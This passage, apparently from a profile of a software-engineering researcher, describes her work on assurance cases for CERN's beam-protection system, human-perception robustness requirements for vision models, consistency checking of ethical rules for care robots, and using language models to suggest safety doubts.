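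That helps only if reviewers look there. Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers who have to dig an argument out of long documents may check its presentation rather than its content. The case for partial formality is therefore strongest where it takes over the checks of logic and leaves reviewers more time to judge the models, the tests and the search for hazards. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) also want more rigour, but in the evidence as well as the reasoning, and they ask engineers to record their reasons for doubt, called defeaters. Defeaters were central to the largest assurance case that Chechik has worked on.

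### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring at almost the speed of light. A single beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can wreck the equipment. A machine protection system uses about 4,000 monitors around the ring. If something goes wrong, it has 400 microseconds to steer the beams out of the ring into a large graphite block.

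Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Vancouver company that assesses safety risks, wrote an assurance case for this system with Viger, who was then Chechik's doctoral student. Jeff Joyce of the company and Claudio Menghi of Bergamo and McMaster universities also collaborated. The team used eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers answer the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. For example, one claim is that the signal to remove the beams will arrive within 100 microseconds. A defeater for this claim is that the signal loop might be damaged. The answer is that the loop carries a continuous signal during normal operation, so a break in the loop triggers the removal of the beams.

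*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) reports that the case has 506 nodes. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues), the first account of the project, gives 509. Both count 146 claims and 105 defeaters. The work took 91.9 working days over about three months, and the developers relied on public documents. Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible beside the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system, but almost any document would seem inexpensive by that comparison. They did not test whether another method could have found the same problems at lower cost.

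Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the case. They confirmed all 102 defeaters that the developers had classed as relevant and identified six more that the developers had missed or misclassified. Precision was therefore 1 (102/102) and recall was 0.94 (102/108). Actual recall could be lower, since this figure cannot include relevant defeaters that neither group thought of.

Ten of the confirmed defeaters were not described in the public documents. Millet and colleagues describe the ten as "unmitigated risks" in the system, while Viger and colleagues more cautiously list seven as residual risks and three as hazards for which the documents they consulted gave no countermeasure. CERN's internal files may cover some of these, so the ten are better evidence of gaps in the public record than of dangers CERN had overlooked.

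The clearest practical benefit was in connecting the parts of the argument. Each developer wrote the branch for one subsystem, and their joint reviews found six places where a branch depended on another. All six lay beneath defeaters. For instance, the claim that the graphite block and its neighbours can absorb a beam holds only if the beam has its normal density, which a different subsystem monitors. The developers had also used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same thing, which confused reviewers until they agreed on common terms. Their editing software had no advanced way to trace the effects of a change, the task that Kokaly's method addresses. Millet and colleagues thought that such a feature would have saved work late in the project.

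The team published the whole case, although companies normally keep theirs confidential. The team won the International System Safety Society's 2023 Scientific Achievement Award. In the University of Toronto's *Team including U of T computer scientists wins ISSS 2023 Scientific Achievement* (2023), Chechik said that the case was, as far as the team knew, the largest openly accessible assurance case. By 2025 Viger was affiliated with both Critical Systems Labs and the University of Toronto.

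Other researchers have since used the case, and one result supports the worry about human judgement. Two safety experts had scored 97 further language-model-generated doubts about the collider. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) compared the experts' scores for how well each doubt was justified. The experts agreed on 61 of the 97, against about 55 expected by chance.

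*Assurance Case Development as Data* (Menghi, Viger and colleagues, including Di Sandro, Joyce and Chechik, 2023) also drew on the project. It suggested treating the process of developing an assurance case as a source of data. The collider team logged 2,543 additions, changes and deletions as it worked. It had already used such records to track how quickly developers added defeaters, which helped show when they understood the system well enough to question CERN's experts. The longer-term aim is software that learns from these logs and makes suggestions, such as pointing out a dependency between subsystems that the developers have missed. This was still a plan in 2025, and it will need logs from many more projects, most of them at companies that do not publish their assurance cases.

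## What has she done and said about the safety of AI systems?

With the methods described so far, someone has to specify what the lift or the sliding door must do before a tool can check it. Engineers use machine learning largely for tasks where they can't write such a specification. Nobody can list the arrangements of pixels that make up a car, for example, so engineers train a model on labelled photographs instead, and have no specification to check it against. In much of her work on AI, Chechik tries to supply the missing requirements.

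### Human sight as a standard

Chechik worked on one such requirement with Salay, her co-author on partial models, and four others. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's. Earlier tests of robustness mostly used changes too small for people to notice, or chose the range of changes arbitrarily. A car's camera has to deal with frost, glare and blur, which people notice but can often see through.

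The rule needs a measure of how much an image has changed. The settings of the editing software won't do, because brightening a dark photograph may make it clearer while brightening a pale one may ruin it. Hu and colleagues used visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how much of the original's information survives and agrees well with human opinion. They define the visual change, Δv, as follows:

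- Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

To choose which changes to study, they went through a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and kept the 954 that apply to single images. They ended up with eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and random noise.

About 2,000 people, recruited online, then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same image. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers. Hu and colleagues sorted these by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. With frost, accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84, and people kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. These limits complete the two kinds of requirement:

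- *Correctness-preservation:* for frost up to 0.84, the model must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images.
- *Prediction-preservation:* for frost up to 0.91, the model must stick to its original answer as often as it does when the frost is barely visible.

The second kind of requirement does not depend on knowing the right answer, so engineers can test it on unlabelled images. A small example shows that a model can meet the first requirement and fail the second. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified one in three photographs and one in three copies with altered brightness. Its accuracy had not dropped, so it met the first requirement. But it changed its answer for one of the six copies and for none of the three faintest changes, so it failed the second. The example also shows a weakness in the first requirement, which a model can meet while being wrong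 most of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The statistical test was extremely strict, which makes this result less serious than it sounds. ResNet50 scored 99.53 per cent on the original images and 99.08 per cent on noisy ones. To pass, its score on the noisy images had to exceed its original score by about one point, to allow for sampling error, which would have required an accuracy above 100 per cent.

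Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lost about half a percentage point of accuracy or less, while those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, lost between 1 and 8 points. Checking consistency as well as accuracy exposed a weakness in one model, which ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images, in both an existing benchmark and the new test, but last for consistency.

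These scores are out of date, since all 13 models predate the 2022 conference, and they cover only one task, deciding whether an image shows a car. The human limits also depend on the set of images used. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on one set and 0.61 on the other. Engineers can reuse a limit for new images of the same kind, but a different task or camera may need a new experiment with people. Hu and colleagues planned to extend the method to detecting objects within a scene and to use the results as evidence in assurance cases. Researchr lists Chechik as a co-author of a 2023 successor, *DecompoVision*, which analyses the reliability of vision systems "through decomposition and reuse".

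### Rules for a care robot

A robot with no fault in its vision can still invade someone's privacy, for example by opening the curtains while helping them dress. Normative requirements are rules that a system must follow for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC) reasons. The people best placed to write them are often lawyers, ethicists or psychologists, who may not read formal logic. They can write the rules in a language close to English, also called SLEEC, in the form "*when* something happens, *then* the system must respond *within* a given time, *unless* an exception applies".

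Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, present a tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, that looks for faults in such rules. Two of their examples concern the dressing robot:

- *Rule A:* when the user asks for the curtains to be open, open them within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed.
- *Rule B:* when the user asks for the curtains to be open, do not open them within 40 minutes.

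The clash is obvious here, but it would be much harder to spot among dozens of rules by different authors. In simplified notation, let R(t) mean that the user makes the request at minute t, U(t) that the user is underdressed then, and O(s) that the curtains open at minute s. The tool works in four steps:

1. It translates Rule A into ∀t [R(t) ∧ ¬U(t) ⇒ ∃s (O(s) ∧ t ≤ s ≤ t + 30)]. For every request from a user who is not underdressed, there is a moment in the next 30 minutes when the curtains open.
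2. It translates Rule B into ∀t [R(t) ⇒ ¬∃s (O(s) ∧ t ≤ s ≤ t + 40)]. After any request, there is no such moment in the next 40 minutes.
3. It adds the condition that Rule A applies at least once: ∃t [R(t) ∧ ¬U(t)]. Otherwise a day on which nobody asks would satisfy both rules.
4. It searches for a sequence of events that makes all three formulas true.

Rules A and B cannot both be followed. If the request comes at minute 0, Rule A requires the curtains to open by minute 30, but Rule B keeps them shut until after minute 40. The solver, LEGOS, returns a proof of this conflict. The tool traces the proof back to the original rules, displays them, and highlights the clauses used in the proof, so the lawyer or ethicist doesn't have to read a formula.

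Real conflicts between rules usually depend on circumstances. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must call the emergency services within five minutes of a smoke alarm, but must not call them if a person is on the floor and does not consent to the call. Each rule is reasonable, and they conflict only when both situations occur together. For such cases, the tool also describes the situation in which the conflict arises.

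Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, including a robot for dressing people, a drone for detecting tree disease and a driver-attention monitor. Three engineers, a safety analyst and one specialist each from law, ethics, philosophy and psychology wrote 233 rules. The tool took less than a minute for each system, and the people who wrote the rules then decided which of the reported problems were real.

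| Problem | Meaning | Real | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total conflict | Applying the rule always breaks some rule | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Rules clash in particular circumstances | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | Other rules already imply this one | 8 | 0 |
| Restrictiveness | The rules stop the system from doing its job | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit something harmful | 38 | 6 |

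The real problems add up to 68, although the abstract gives 62 and Kolyakov and colleagues later gave 40 for 233 rules. On any count, the tool found faults that the rule writers had missed when they met to check their rules by hand. More than half of the 68 were gaps, and the most common repair was to add a rule. The rule writers thought that going straight to the tool would have saved them at least ten hours.

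These authors also co-authored the research, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool. There was no control group. The check for situational conflicts also misses some indirect ones, and the check for gaps covers only the harms that somebody has thought to describe. More fundamentally, the tool checks whether the rules are consistent, but not whether they are good or whether the robot will follow them, since it may, for example, fail to recognise that its user is underdressed.

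Kolyakov and colleagues also reported what eight people had found difficult about the first version. This group had the same mix of professions, with a doctor in place of one engineer. The tool did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so users often had to guess what was wrong. Its explanations listed the value of every measurement at every moment, most of them irrelevant to the problem. The new version has an editor that catches such errors and suggests completions, and its explanations leave out the irrelevant values.

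Four people then tried both versions, with different systems for each. All four worked faster with the new one, taking on average 43 per cent less time to resolve a conflict and 52 per cent less to fill a gap. With four participants, this is only an encouraging sign, and some of the gain came from the editor's suggestions rather than the clearer explanations. For gaps, the new version also lists existing rules that might be relevant. The list helped when it had three rules, but a list of nine was not much better than reading through the whole set.

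Feng and Chechik worked with researchers at Iowa and Stanford to translate the SLEEC problems for cvc5, a general-purpose solver. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (Mohamed, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared cvc5 with LEGOS on 1,362 problems. LEGOS solved them all. With the best translation, cvc5 failed to solve 35 within 20 seconds but was faster on the rest, probably because LEGOS often needs several rounds of solving where cvc5 needs one.

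The disagreements between the two solvers matter more than the speed, because they exposed several soundness bugs in the translation from SLEEC rules into logic. These bugs, one of which arose from a clash between variable names, could make the tool give wrong answers. The researchers fixed them, and others in cvc5, over several rounds. A proof that two rules conflict is unreliable if the formulas don't match the rules, so a second solver is a valuable safeguard. The comparison would be even more reassuring if people outside the project had made it.

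### Language models as a source of doubts

Safety engineers who build an assurance case by eliminative argumentation, as the Large Hadron Collider team did, can answer only the defeaters they have thought of. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, a 2023 vision paper, proposed asking a language model to suggest more defeaters.

Viger, Chechik and five colleagues tested the idea on two industrial assurance cases, one for the collider's protection system and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model produced 171 defeaters with few significant hallucinations. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25 per cent of them (about 43) as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Viger (2025) presented the work to the Software Certification Consortium in May 2025.

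Each defeater identifies a flaw, where it lies and why it matters. In one example that Rohlinger and colleagues reproduce from the data, the model generated the objection that the collider relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. Two safety experts scored each part from 0 to 2. This defeater got full marks for the flaw and its location but only 1 for the reason, because it rested only on the assumption that the monitors might fail.

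Whether a 25 per cent yield is good depends on how much work it takes to reject the other 75 per cent. Missing a hazard can do far more harm than spending an extra hour reading, which is a reason to generate many doubts. But the reading takes expert judgement, and the two experts agreed even less about the cruise-control defeaters than about the collider's. They gave the stated reasons the same score in 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the scoring instead, but they trained it on defeaters the experts had agreed on, which may be the easier ones. They also cite a more basic objection by Graydon (2025), who found that many supposed defeaters are really hazards or failures of the system. If so, a general search for defeaters may not replace a proper safety analysis.

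Yu and colleagues at York University in Toronto and the University of Ottawa instead asked four language models to review whole assurance cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to use, so human reviewers were still necessary. Current models are considerably stronger than those in either study, so the 25 per cent figure in particular should not be taken as a limit.

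### The Toronto project and her public statements

Chechik belongs to a Canadian research project on safe AI, "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems", led by David Lie of the University of Toronto. In July 2024 the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence agency, and the research funder NSERC announced $5.6 million for the project over four years. It has 18 researchers at four universities (CSE and NSERC, 2024, *CSE and NSERC to fund research on robust, secure and safe artificial intelligence*). The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director David Lie and collaborators awarded $5.6 million for cutting-edge research* names Chechik as one of them. The project aims to train AI models where reliable data are scarce, make them robust, fair and interpretable, and write guidelines that help users comply with regulations. Kolyakov and colleagues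 thank the NSERC-CSE partnership for funding LEGOS-SLEEC.

Chechik has said little about AI in her own name. She gave a keynote, "On Safety, Assurance, and Reliability: A Software Engineering Perspective", at the ESEC/FSE conference in 2022, and helped present a tutorial on SLEEC requirements at ICSE in 2025. The works cited here contain no statement by her on AI regulation, alignment or catastrophic risk.

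Feng and colleagues, a group of 14 that includes Chechik, go further and describe their long-term goal as systems that "operate ethically, responsibly, and in harmony with human values and societal norms". The 2026 paper by SIGSOFT's leadership, which she also co-signed, is more concerned with the future of the profession. In it, Di Penta and colleagues observe that AI now solves old software-engineering problems better and can automate others for the first time. They then ask whether AI researchers, who know the technology more deeply, might "do it better". Developing engineering methods for AI systems raises a different problem, because some of that work now looks much like the research at machine-learning conferences.

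The seven authors admit they have no easy answers. They conjecture that the complexity and reach of modern software, including AI systems, will make software-engineering research more important than ever, but warn that this research should not be reduced to applying AI to software development. They give no evidence for the conjecture, and as leaders of a software-engineering society, they have an obvious interest in it being true. Chechik's own research offers some support, since the work on vision and on care robots began with the engineer's question of what the system must do.
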